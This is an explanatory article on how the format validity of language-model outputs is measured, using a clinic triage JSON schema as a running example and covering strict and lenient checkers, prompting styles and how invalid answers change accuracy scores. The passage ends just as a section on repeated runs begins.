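# Output-format validity in language models: how it is measured, and how examples and chain-of-thought affect it

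## What a required output format is, and the three kinds of prompt compared

Much of the text that language models produce now goes to other software instead of a human reader. This software usually needs each answer in a fixed form, such as a record with certain named fields. An answer is valid when it passes a check against that form. The format validity rate is the number of valid answers divided by the number requested, and evaluators report it to measure how far a program can rely on a model.

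People hardly notice when an answer is in the wrong format, because they can still understand it. A nurse takes the same meaning from "High", "high urgency" and "I'd see this one today". A program that files messages into three queues looks in a known place for one of three exact words, and it cannot file the message if it finds anything else.

The program may then stop with an error, ask the model again, or pass a damaged record to the next program. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *SLOT* that when a model's answer triggers a function or feeds another model, an early mistake spreads to later stages. Asking again takes time and costs money. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) ran a three-step question-answering pipeline in which each step needed one valid answer and allowed up to three more tries after a failure. On one question set, Claude Opus 4.8 used 3.04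 attempts per run, almost the minimum of three, while Claude Haiku 4.5 used 7.96.

### JSON and the schema

JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text notation for data, is a common choice of format. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), an internet standard published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines its grammar. A JSON object consists of name/value pairs inside curly brackets. Each name is in double quotation marks, a colon separates it from its value, and commas separate the pairs.

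JSON Schema's *What is a schema?* explains that two developers can describe the same person in valid JSON in quite different ways. A program that requests a record therefore needs the record's fields and the format of their values specified in advance. A schema is a written specification of the form an answer must take: its fields, their types and their allowed values.

Take a clinic that wants software to sort incoming messages from patients. Each answer must give an urgency (low, medium or high) and a reason of at most 80 characters. In the JSON Schema language, which is itself written in JSON, the schema looks like this:

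```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "urgency": {"enum": ["low", "medium", "high"]},
    "reason": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 80}
  },
  "required": ["urgency", "reason"]
}
```

*JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2020) defines each of these keywords exactly. `enum` requires the value to equal one of the listed items, so "High" with a capital fails. `maxLength` allows a text of up to 80 characters. Without the `required` line, which is easy to forget, both fields are optional and an empty object, `{}`, would pass. An answer is valid against the schema only if it meets every constraint.

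### Four answers to one message

Suppose a patient writes, "I've had chest tightness since this morning, and it gets worse on the stairs." Here are four answers a model might give.

The valid answer:

```
{"urgency": "high", "reason": "Chest tightness since this morning, worse on exertion"}
```

The program parses the text (turns it into a data record), finds both fields in order and puts the message in the high queue.

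The fenced answer, which has the same object inside a code fence, the triple backticks that chat windows use to display code:

~~~
```json
{"urgency": "high", "reason": "Chest tightness since this morning, worse on exertion"}
```
~~~

JSON allows only white space around the object, so a strict program reports an error at the first backtick of a code fence. A lenient program removes the fence and then reads the object.

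The "urgent" answer:

```
{"urgency": "urgent", "reason": "Chest tightness since this morning, worse on exertion"}
```

This parses but fails the schema check. A program that skipped the check would try to look up a queue that does not exist.

The prose answer:

```
This sounds serious. Chest tightness that gets worse with effort
needs attention today, so I would treat the message as high urgency.
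```

The parser fails on the first letter, although the nurse would have understood the answer at once.

In practice, some of these mistakes are much more common than others. Verma put a schema in the prompt and collected 3,997 answers, retries included, from nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. Of the 1,126 that failed, 681 began with a code fence. Another 263 broke a length limit like the 80-character one above, 9 had prose before the object, and 8 used a value that was not on the list. At most one unfenced answer contained no JSON object. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the failures, so these proportions mostly describe that model.

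*Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) reports the same faults in a system that turns doctors' notes into records and billing codes. The DeepSeek and Phi models consistently added the code fence, while gpt-oss:20b added it only occasionally. Some others broke the required format by adding "helpful" text. Mistral returned the bare object every time.

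### Valid is not the same as correct

Here is another answer to the patient with chest tightness:

```
{"urgency": "low", "reason": "Mild discomfort after climbing stairs"}
```

The answer is valid but wrong. The IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026) notes that a schema check is quick partly because it looks nothing up. For the same reason, it cannot compare the answer with what the patient wrote. *JSON Schema* therefore expects a validation tool for any complicated format to work in two phases, first checking structure and then using ordinary program code to check meaning.

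An answer can also be correct but invalid. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. A short hand-written prompt asked for a JSON object with a reasoning field and an answer field. The format validity rate was 0% because GPT-4o wrapped its objects in code fences. When the researchers extracted the answers with a more lenient parser, 95.7% were correct. They then had another model rewrite the prompt over several rounds of testing, and on average 95.2% of GPT-4o's answers were both valid and correct.

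The fenced answer is less of a worry for the clinic because it causes an error that somebody will see, whereas the valid "low" goes to the back of the queue unnoticed.

Evaluators who care about both the format and the content of an output have to score them separately. Wang and colleagues measure schema accuracy, which is whether the output matches the schema, and content similarity, which is how close its values are in meaning to those of a reference answer. In one of their comparisons, Qwen-2.5-14B turned short factual texts into JSON with two constrained-decoding tools, which block any token that would break the required form. Schema accuracy was 100% with both tools, but content similarity was 79.3% with one and 53.5% with the other.

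### The same request as three prompts

The clinic can word its request in several ways. Each version below is structured prompting, which means the clinic requests the format in the prompt and no software enforces it.

A zero-shot prompt has instructions and no solved examples:

```
Sort the patient's message by urgency. Reply with one JSON object
and nothing else. It has two fields: "urgency", which is "low",
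"medium" or "high", and "reason", a string of at most 80 characters.
```

Input: I've had chest tightness since this morning, and it gets
worse on the stairs.
```

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) defined the term in this sense in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They also noted that a description can leave the format unclear even to a human. Their example was a request for a table of 200-metre world records, which doesn't specify what the table should contain or how to lay it out.

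A few-shot prompt adds some solved examples, each an input with its desired output:

```
[the same instructions]

Input: Could I have a copy of my vaccination record?
Output: {"urgency": "low", "reason": "Asks for a document, no symptoms"}

Input: The rash from my new cream has spread to both arms.
Output: {"urgency": "medium", "reason": "Spreading rash after a new cream"}

Input: I've had chest tightness since this morning, and it gets
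worse on the stairs.
Output:
```

Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples. The examples do not change the model's weights; they are more text for it to continue. They could help with format because they show the bare object, the lower-case "low" and a reason of about the right length, but whether models copy all of these features has to be measured.

A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning before the answer:

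```
Rate the urgency of the patient's message. First work through the
symptoms step by step. Then, on the last line, give one JSON object
with two fields: "urgency", which is "low", "medium" or "high", and
"reason", a string of at most 80 characters.
```

Input: I've had chest tightness since this morning, and it gets
worse on the stairs.
```

The prompt can no longer include the words "and nothing else" because it now encourages the model to write prose before the object. The program therefore has to find where the reasoning ends and the answer starts.

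This is a zero-shot version, but the technique began with examples. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built their prompts from triples of input, reasoning and output, using eight triples for most arithmetic tests. On GSM8K, this more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models they tried. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added only "Let's think step by step". This raised one GPT-3 model's score on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%.

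Without examples, Kojima and colleagues needed a second prompt, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get the answer in a usable form. Even then, they kept only the first piece of text that fitted the format, so their program would take 375 from "probably 375 and 376". Few-shot prompts did not need this extra step because every example already ended in the right form.

The three kinds of prompt overlap because a chain-of-thought prompt may or may not contain examples. Any comparison of its output-format validity with that of a plain few-shot prompt therefore depends on which version the evaluator used.

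In the answers above, the "reason" field in the clinic's schema comes after the urgency, so it can't inform the model's choice of urgency as a chain of thought could. Wei and colleagues tested reasoning placed after the answer and found that it did about as well as no reasoning.

### Reasoning models

All of this assumes a model that reasons at length only when prompted to. Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning (training by reward), to produce a long reasoning trace before the final answer without being asked.

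*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such training process. The researchers trained a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from a base model without giving it worked demonstrations of reasoning. For each question, they sampled 16 outputs, scored them by fixed rules, and adjusted the model towards the outputs that scored above the group's average. One rule rewarded a correct final answer, which for mathematics had to appear in a set place, such as a box, so that a program could check it. A second rule, with equal weight, rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between designated tags. Over the training, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

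The reasoning therefore comes from training, and it appears even when the prompt never mentions it. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for its older o-series models, calls "think step by step" unnecessary for this reason and warns that it can make results worse. The guide suggests starting with a zero-shot prompt and adding examples if the output requirements are complex.

The trace also usually arrives separately from the answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's documentation for developers, describes a response in which thinking blocks come before text blocks. The clinic's program can read only the text block and get the JSON object without the reasoning that precedes it when an ordinary model thinks step by step in its answer. Developers cannot switch thinking off on several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, so evaluators cannot test those models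 without it.

Even when the reasoning trace is separate, the text block may contain more than the answer. In one of Anthropic's examples, a question about a greatest common divisor, the text block opens with a Markdown heading and then explains the method. The prompt did not request a particular format, but a JSON parser would have failed on the first character.

### How format-following became something to measure

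Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, an early and influential test, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Human evaluation was slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and using a language model as the judge introduced other errors, so they used only instructions that a simple program could verify, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. They chose 25 kinds of instruction and wrote 541 prompts around them. Under the stricter of IFEval's two scoring methods, GPT-4 as of November 2023 followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts, and Google's PaLM 2 Small did so in 43.1%.

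JSON was one of the 25 kinds, but the instruction required only that the entire output be in JSON, without specifying any fields, so the "urgent" answer would have passed. Wang and colleagues test against a full schema, as does Verma. This is closer to what the clinic's program needs and gives a model many more ways to fail.

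## How a checker decides whether an answer is valid

A checker is a program that extracts an answer, parses it and tests it against the schema. Its author makes small decisions, such as how to handle code fences, and these decisions can matter more than the choice of model. For example, GPT-4o scored 0% validity on arithmetic problems because the checker did not remove code fences.

### The steps

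A checker for the clinic's messages works roughly like this:

A checker takes the model's raw text, a schema and a mode. In strict mode, it uses the entire text as the candidate answer. Otherwise, it extracts a candidate by removing a code fence or finding an object in the text, and it marks the answer invalid if it finds nothing.

    record = parse_as_JSON(candidate)
    if parsing failed: return "invalid: not JSON"

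    if a required field is missing or a value has the wrong type:
        return "invalid: fields or types"
    if a value is off its list, breaks its pattern or is too long:
        return "invalid: values"
    if two fields contradict each other:
        return "invalid: linked fields"

    return "valid"
```

Parsing tests only JSON's grammar, so an object can parse and still have none of the right fields. *Less Is More* (2026) describes building small language models into a phone app. The app required fields called "word" and "hints", but the model sometimes translated the field names along with the content and returned "palabra" and "dicas".

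The value tests cover allowed values, patterns and lengths. A pattern specifies which strings are acceptable. Verma required identifiers to be 3 to 31 characters long, start with a letter, and contain only lower-case letters, digits and underscores. A GPT-5.6 model turned a street address into `888_7th_avenue`, a sensible identifier that fails because it starts with a digit.

Rules that link fields are checked last. One of Verma's requires the field "entity_count" to equal the number of entities listed. JSON Schema has no keyword for this, so Verma wrote the rule in Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. Pydantic runs such rules only on records whose individual fields have all passed. Of Verma's 3,997 answers, 2,875 met that condition, and none of them broke a cross-field rule. The other 1,122 were never checked against these rules, so they may contain uncounted contradictions.

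The schema test can also be loose. By default, Pydantic converts some values to the right type, so the text "3" can pass as the number 3. It also ignores fields that the schema does not mention. The clinic's schema allows extra fields too, because JSON Schema permits them unless the author sets `additionalProperties` to false.

### Strict and lenient checking

Strict checking tests the raw text as it stands. Lenient checking first removes wrappers or searches the text for an answer. Here are the clinic's four answers under both, with a lenient checker that removes code fences and otherwise looks for an object in curly brackets:

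| Answer | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answer | valid | valid |
| Fenced answer | invalid: not JSON | valid |
| "Urgent" answer | invalid: values | invalid: values |
| Prose answer | invalid: not JSON | invalid: nothing found |

Only the fenced answer gets a different result. The "urgent" answer fails both times because extraction does not change the values, and the prose answer fails both times because it contains no object to extract. An even more lenient checker could search the prose for "low", "medium" or "high". It would find "high" in this answer, but also in "I would not call this high urgency".

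Lenient checkers also differ from each other. *Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a system whose prompt requires a single JSON object but whose parser also accepts one inside a code fence or surrounded by prose. The parser uses the contents of a fence if there is one. Otherwise, it takes the first balanced object, from an opening brace to its matching closing brace, and discards the surrounding prose. Another common rule takes everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace. If a model writes a draft object and then a corrected one, the first-object rule returns the draft, while the first-to-last rule returns both objects and any text between them, which does not parse as JSON.

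*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) shows how much the parsing rule can affect a study. In one phase, the parser used the first-to-last rule. In another, it required the whole reply to be a single JSON value and removed a fence only if the fence enclosed the entire reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote prose before its JSON object, and 309 of its replies failed in the stricter phase. The first-to-last rule would have accepted 308 of them. A second failed parse disqualified an agent, and so many agents dropped out that the researchers had to exclude all 50 worlds they had run with that model.

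Changing the parser can also raise or lower measured accuracy. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) tested models that label claims about numbers as true or false. A strict JSON parser rejected 58.3% of one model's outputs. Of the 3,599 rejected outputs, 96.8% contained a valid label, typically followed by a paragraph of reasoning, and a parser that searched for the label reduced the failure rate to 1.9%. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 72.6% on true claims that the researchers had negated to make them false, but average accuracy fell from 79.1% to 71.5% on claims that they had altered but left true. The strict parser had been discarding many right answers in the first case and many wrong ones in the second. The answers that a strict parser accepts are therefore not a random sample of what the model wrote.

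### IFEval's strict and loose scores

IFEval, a 2023 test of instructions that a program can verify, reports both a strict score and a loose score. Zhou and colleagues introduced the loose score because an exact match can fail even when the model did what the prompt asked. For example, if the prompt asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text break the match.

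The two scores work as follows:

```
strict: the response follows the instruction
loose:  at least one of eight versions of the response
        follows the instruction
```

The eight versions come from three changes: removing asterisks and similar font marks, removing the first line (to skip "Sure, here it is:"), and removing the last line (to skip "Hope it helps."). The program tries the response as it stands, then with each change alone, each pair of changes, and all three together. Removing the first and last lines would also remove the fence from the clinic's fenced answer.

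The loose score can also be wrong, because it sometimes accepts answers that break an instruction. For example, a 55-word answer to a prompt with a 50-word limit passes once the program drops an eight-word opening line. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

Choosing strict or loose scoring made little difference to the results. Under loose scoring, the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction was 2.4 percentage points higher for GPT-4 and 3.9 points higher for PaLM 2 Small. The gap is probably small because a stray opening line makes a JSON object invalid but doesn't violate most of the 25 kinds of instruction, such as using a keyword.

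Developers still report both scores. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives both, but a response that is incoherent or in the wrong language scores zero, however many of the explicit instructions it follows.

### Containing JSON and being JSON

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, examined which models could judge other models' output. A program has to read the judge's verdict, so they first tested the format of verdicts from 37 models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025. This test did not measure whether the verdicts were right.

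They tried four formats. One put the verdict at the end of the reply, and another put it in double square brackets. The other two asked for a JSON object with an explanation and a verdict. "Contains valid JSON" allowed other text around the object, while "pure JSON" required a reply that a parser could read directly.

Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably used the brackets and included the JSON object, but only a few consistently returned pure JSON, so requiring it would have excluded most models. Biskupski and Kleber used a more lenient test, keeping a model if at least 90% of its replies contained valid JSON. This left 30 of the 37 models. Six of the seven they dropped had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and the seventh was Granite 3.1 MoE 3B. The test used only 15 entries from one dataset, so a model near the threshold could have passed or failed by chance.

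They made an exception for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which left out closing brackets or put stray spaces in field names and verdicts. They did not want to lose a leading model so early, so they extended their parser to repair these faults. That was reasonable for a search for good judges, but it means that Gemini's later formatting results come from a parser adapted to its mistakes.

After further rounds testing correctness and speed, 12 models remained, and most formatted about 99% of their outputs correctly. Some of the remaining failures were like the clinic's "urgent" answer. When asked to choose between "similar" and "not_similar", GPT-4o-mini and two other models sometimes replied "somewhat_similar". Other failures were refusals to judge harmful material, which also counted as format errors, although better formatting instructions would not have prevented them.

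Wang and colleagues instead required the entire response to be valid JSON. With prompting alone, Qwen-2.5-14B averaged 0.0% schema accuracy over five datasets and Llama-3.3-70B averaged 23.9%. Both models had passed Biskupski and Kleber's 90% test. The tasks and schemas also differed, so the checkers may not explain the whole gap, but a model that wrapped every JSON object in a code fence would pass Biskupski and Kleber's test and score 0% on Wang and colleagues'.

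### What a single failure rate hides

In Verma's study of why answers fail, strict checking rejected 28.2% of the 3,997 attempts overall, but only 9.3% of the attempts by models other than Claude Haiku 4.5.

Verma's classifier assigns each failed answer one main cause, in two stages. It first checks the raw text for three faults: a code fence at the start, prose before the object, or a copy of the schema instead of a record that conforms to it. If it finds none of these, it takes the cause from Pydantic's error, such as text that exceeds the length limit. If Pydantic reports several errors, the classifier uses the most frequent kind.

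After code fences (60.5% of failures) and length (23.4%), the most common causes were broken patterns (11.2%) and copied schemas (3.4%). The mix varied a great deal between models, even when their failure rates were close:

| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common cause | Share of its failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.6% | broken pattern | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | length | 64.3% |
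| GPT-4o | 16.0% | copied schema | 72.5% |

These shares rest on only 28 to 40 failures per model, but the differences are large. The three models fail in different ways, which a developer couldn't tell from the failure rates alone. Raising a length limit, for example, would help with Sonnet 4.6's failures but wouldn't stop GPT-4o from copying the schema.

The classifier checks for fences first, so it counts a fenced answer as a fence failure even if the answer has other faults. Verma removed the fences from all 681 such answers and checked them again. This time 48.0% passed, and all but 27 of the other 354 failed mainly on length. Only two models used fences. Of Haiku 4.5's fenced answers, 54.7% had another fault, compared with 9.8% (4 of 41) of Claude Sonnet 5's. Removing the fences cut the overall failure rate from 28.2% to 20.0%. It would have fallen to about 11% if none of the fenced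 answers had had another fault.

Before each retry, Verma's pipeline showed the model its failed answer and the error message. Haiku 4.5 began all 475 of its first attempts with a code fence, despite an instruction in the prompt not to use one. On the second attempt, 240 answers passed and 165 still had a fence. From the third attempt onward, no answers had fences, and every failure was due to length.

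The loop eventually produced a valid answer in 451 of the 475 cases. In the other 24, the first and last attempts both exceeded the length limit on the same field, but the fence kept the parser from detecting this in the first attempt, so the error message reported invalid JSON and did not mention length. In 23 of these cases, the model received the length error only once before its attempts ran out. Verma suggests removing the fence before writing the error message, so that the first message reports the underlying fault. Nobody has yet tested whether this would help.

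Sonnet 4.6's length failures were mostly answers with text only slightly too long. Eight of its notes, for example, had between 251 and 315 characters, and the limit was 250. When Verma rechecked the same 178 stored answers against a schema with much higher limits, the number of failures fell from 28 (15.7%) to 10 (5.6%). In a fresh run with the higher limits, 7.4% of 324 attempts failed, none of them on length. The clinic may have a good reason for its 80-character limit, such as the width of a screen, but the limit will probably affect its validity rate.

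A length limit can also be part of a pattern. Verma's identifier pattern capped the length at 31 characters, so the classifier recorded an overlong identifier as a broken pattern. When Verma loosened the pattern to allow an initial digit, the number of identifiers with a forbidden first digit fell from four to none across two GPT-5.6 models. The same models produced four overlong identifiers before the change and ten after. These numbers are too small to measure an effect, but they show how a developer could respond to "broken pattern" by fixing the wrong part of the pattern.

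Verma also tried three versions of the prompt on Haiku 4.5. The baseline asked for JSON only, without code fences. A more forceful version repeated this in capitals and warned that the program would reject anything else. The third, which Verma calls few-shot, showed a small JSON object without a fence as correct and the same object in a fence as incorrect. It contained no solved question, so it is not a few-shot prompt in the usual sense.

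| Haiku 4.5, share of attempts | Baseline | Forceful | "Few-shot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 1,066 | 189 | 176 |
| Failed | 64.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| Code fence | 49.0% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Length as main cause | 14.4% | 16.4% | 22.7% |
| Length, including under a fence | 37.8% | 30.2% | 36.9% |

With fewer fences, more of the overlong answers showed up as overlong. As the last row shows, the results in the fourth row don't necessarily mean that the prompts with fewer fences made the model write longer texts.

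Verma warns against reading the second row as evidence that an example helps. The two new prompts had far fewer attempts than the baseline, ran after it had finished, and did not use a matched set of questions. The difference may come from the questions or the time of collection, and Verma draws no conclusion about which prompt works better.

To test the classifier, Verma labelled another 100 failures by hand without seeing the classifier's labels. Their labels agreed on 69. In 18 of the 31 disagreements, Verma could not confirm by eye a length error that Pydantic had reported, because few people can tell 251 characters from 250 by looking. Six disagreements concerned fenced answers, such as whether to label the fence or the fault beneath it. In the other seven, Verma had put a broken pattern in another category. None of the 31 disagreements showed that the classifier had misapplied its definitions.

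The 69% therefore reflects what a person can judge by eye and the boundaries between categories more than the accuracy of the counts. An earlier check found 97% agreement, but Verma could see the classifier's label on the screen, which probably influenced the labelling. Verma wrote the classifier and did all of the labelling, so an independent check would still be useful. The verdicts of valid or invalid do not depend on these labels, and when Verma reran the validator on every stored answer, it reproduced every verdict.

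### Checking the extraction rule

A lenient checker needs to be tested too, because its extraction rule can miss an answer that is there or return text that is not the model's answer. People usually measure both errors by reading a sample of responses and comparing each one with what the rule extracted.

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, did this for a benchmark of simple arithmetic. Their prompts asked for the final answer in a box, a LaTeX command that puts a frame around it. If the program found no usable box, it looked for a phrase such as "the answer is", then for a code block, and finally for numbers in the last lines. The researchers read 500 responses by hand:

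| Rule | Responses handled | Successful extractions | False extractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 68.4% | 94.2% | 0.3% |
| Answer phrase | 22.3% | 88.7% | 1.8% |
| Code block | 5.1% | 85.3% | 2.4% |
| Last lines | 4.2% | 72.1% | 8.7% |
| All rules in order | 100% | 98.7% | 0.9% |

Rules that rely more on guesswork return the wrong result more often. Together, the rules succeed more often than any single rule, presumably because a response that one rule can't handle is passed to the next. Almost half of the remaining failures were responses that gave several contradictory answers, where a human reader could not have picked one either.

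The program also tests whether each candidate is plausible, and this test depends on correctness as well as format. For a sorting task, it accepts a list only if the numbers are in the right order. It would therefore count a wrongly sorted list in a correctly formatted box as a failed extraction, even though its format is valid.

A rule that works well on average can also fail on almost every response from one model. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern-based extraction failed on 97.6% of EuroLLM 1.7B's responses to ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, but on 0.0% of those from EuroLLM 9B, a larger model in the same family. A hand check can easily miss a failure like this unless it includes responses from every model under test.

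The choice of responses for human review also affects which scoring errors the review can find. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), one author reviewed 1,280 items and disagreed with the program on 17, an agreement of 98.7%. For most of the benchmarks, the reviewed items were responses that the program had scored as wrong or could not read. Reviewing these is a good way to find extraction errors that lowered a model's score, but it cannot find cases where the program extracted the wrong text and that text happened to match the correct answer.

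The rest of the checker deserves the same attention, particularly if a language model wrote it. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, had people review model-generated checking code. One check for Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, required a heading, a list and emphasis, and the reviewers changed it to accept any one of these. A JSON check also counted words, so an overlong answer would have lost marks for its JSON as well as its length.

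### Using a model as the judge of format

Some formats are hard to test with code, such as a clinic's house style for referral letters, even though a colleague could see at a glance whether a letter followed it. Evaluators sometimes have a language model judge such cases. *FOFO* (2024), a benchmark of format-following across many specialist domains, used GPT-4 to judge whether each response had the required format.

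Wang and colleagues object that such a judge can pass an answer on one run and fail the same answer on the next. They consider this unacceptable when the output goes to an agent or triggers a function. The judge's errors also affect the score, which is why IFEval doesn't use one.

*OpenComputer* (2026) compared a coded checker with a model judge on 120 tasks that AI agents had attempted on a computer. The coded checker agreed with human reviewers on 113 tasks and the model judge on 95. This is only loosely comparable to checking a text format, where both would read the same text, because here the code could read the application's state directly while the judge worked from screenshots. For the clinic's JSON, though, code can test every constraint in the schema exactly, so a model judge would only add cost and another source of error.

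## From single verdicts to a reliability figure

A checker gives one verdict per answer, and an evaluator turns the verdicts into rates by counting. With reference answers to compare against, the evaluator can also count how many of the valid answers are correct. The counts give four rates:

```
V            = valid answers / all answers requested
A            = correct valid answers / valid answers
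V × A        = correct valid answers / all answers requested
V × (1 − A)  = wrong valid answers / all answers requested
```

V is the format validity rate, and A is the accuracy among valid answers. Strict accuracy, V × A, is the share of all answers that are both valid and correct. The wrong-but-valid rate, V × (1 − A), is the share of all answers that pass the format check but have wrong content.

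Suppose the clinic gives the same 1,000 messages to two models, and nurses have already agreed on the right urgency for each message:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| A | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Valid and correct | 792 | 748 |
| Valid and wrong | 198 | 102 |
| Invalid | 10 | 150 |

### Dropping invalid answers or counting them as wrong

Model 2 leads by 0.88 to 0.80 if the evaluator drops the invalid answers, but model 1 leads by 0.792 to 0.748 if the evaluator counts them as wrong. Both calculations are correct. Strict accuracy, which counts invalid answers as wrong, measures how often the clinic's current software would get a right answer it can use. Accuracy among valid answers measures how far the clinic can trust a message that has reached a queue.

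The clinic might also consider how bad each kind of error is. Model 1 misfiles 96 more messages than model 2 but leaves 140 fewer for a person to sort. Model 2 is therefore the better choice if misfiling a message is more than about 1.5 times as bad as having to sort one by hand.

A researcher may instead want to know how often each model's answer had the right urgency, regardless of format. The counts give only bounds on this. Model 2's accuracy would be 0.748 if all 150 of its invalid answers had the wrong urgency, and 0.898 if they all had the right one. Model 1's accuracy is between 0.792 and 0.802. Model 2 is more accurate than model 1 if more than 36% of its invalid answers have the right urgency, and less accurate if fewer than 29% do. Somebody would have to read a sample of those answers to estimate the percentage.

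Dropping the invalid answers amounts to assuming that 88% of them are right, which is unsafe when hard questions produce more of them. Suppose 700 of the messages are easy and 300 are hard. Model 2 gives a valid answer to every easy message and gets 97% of them right, but it gives a valid answer to only half of the hard ones and gets 46% of those right. This produces the totals in the table (679 + 69 = 748 correct out of 850 valid). If 46% of the 150 invalid answers are also right, model 2's accuracy over all the messages is 0.817. The figure of 0.88 is higher because answers to easy messages make up 82% of the valid answers, while easy messages are only 70% of the total.

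The treatment of invalid answers can also change how models appear to compare. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested models that read images on 2,548 Vietnamese multiple-choice questions. Llama-4-Maverick scored 38.4% and Llama-4-Scout, a smaller model in the same family, scored 49.1%. The paper mentions the Llama models as a case where a larger model did not do better. However, the researchers' program could extract an answer from only 77.1% of Maverick's responses, compared with 94.5% of Scout's. If unreadable responses counted as wrong, as the paper's discussion of formatting implies, accuracy among readable answers was about 50% for Maverick and 52% for Scout. Most of the gap could then be due to format, although these two figures have the same weakness as the 0.88 above.

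Researchers sometimes keep only the questions for which a model gave a readable first answer, which drops items before the main measurement starts. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of how context and wording affect the facts a model can produce, includes a test of this filtering. Requiring strict JSON within 32 tokens (word pieces) led to malformed first answers, which changed the set of eligible questions, but the effect under study stayed comparatively stable.

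### Correcting a score for format failures

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, wanted to compare four models of the time across 15 output formats without reading invalid answers by hand. They rejected the practice of filling in a default answer when extraction fails, because the default may not be what the model wrote. Instead, they divided strict accuracy by the format validity rate:

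```
estimated accuracy = (V × A) / V = A
```

This correction gives the same number as dropping the invalid answers and computing accuracy on the rest. It assumes that invalid answers are right as often as valid ones. That may be reasonable for a model that adds a code fence to some answers more or less at random, but it is doubtful for a model that breaks the format on questions it is more likely to get wrong.

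Do and colleagues also give a condition for when the estimate is reliable:

```
V ≥ 1 / (1 + n × (ε / (t × s))²)
```

Here n is the number of answers, ε is the margin of error the evaluator accepts, s is the standard deviation of scores among valid answers, and t is a constant close to 2 for 95% confidence. The same condition follows from treating the valid answers as a simple random sample of all answers. It therefore accounts for chance error but assumes there is no selection bias.

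Meeting this condition gives little protection. With a margin of 5 percentage points, 200 answers and half of the valid ones correct, V has to be at least 0.66. With the clinic's 1,000 messages and model 2's accuracy of 0.88, a V of 0.14 would be enough. Model 2's V of 0.85 easily meets the condition, yet its estimate in the example with hard messages is 6.3 points too high. A larger test makes the condition easier to meet but does not change the selection.

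In Do and colleagues' experiments, 78.3% of the estimates met the condition. On multiple-choice questions, Mistral-7B's estimated accuracy averaged 58.7% when it had to answer with an option's letter and 4.2% when it had to write out the option's text. The second figure is hard to interpret as a measure of knowledge, because guessing among four options would score about 25%. It may be so low partly because the researchers set the estimate to zero whenever V was zero, even though there was then nothing to estimate from.

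### Validity depends on the type of answer

The validity rate also depends on what the prompt requests. Shi, Ousidhoum and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework*, gave 11 models between 10 and 1,000 social media posts at a time and asked questions about the whole set. Depending on the question, the prompt required exactly "yes" or "no", a single whole number, or a percentage such as "85%". A valid answer had to parse and fall within the allowed range. The researchers report the average validity rate over all models for each of eight datasets:

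| Answer type | Lowest dataset | Highest dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| Number | 84.7% | 93.7% |
| Percentage | 77.3% | 86.8% |

The order was the same in all eight datasets, with yes/no answers valid most often and percentages least often. The difficulty of the questions, rather than of the format, may explain part of the difference, because the percentage questions required arithmetic over the whole set of posts, while many of the yes/no questions were only about whether something was present. The researchers also limited answers to 20 tokens, which would cut off a model that started to show its working.

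Any overall figure depends on the mix of questions. Averaged over the datasets, the rates are about 96% for yes/no questions, 90% for number questions and 84% for percentage questions. The benchmark has 289 yes/no, 91 number and 90 percentage questions, so the overall rate is about 92%. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would give about 90% for the same models.

Shi and colleagues gave every invalid answer the worst possible score. For questions with a numerical answer, this raised the average error by 0.074 on datasets where each post has one label and by 0.057 where a post can have several. These increases are large compared with the best model's error, which was between 0.18 and 0.30 on each dataset, although weaker models probably account for much of them. The researchers point out that part of the difference between the two groups of datasets comes from formatting, not from the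 quality of the predictions.

### Running the same prompt again

So far, V describes one answer to each message. To judge a model's reliability, a developer also needs to know whether the model would produce a valid answer again.

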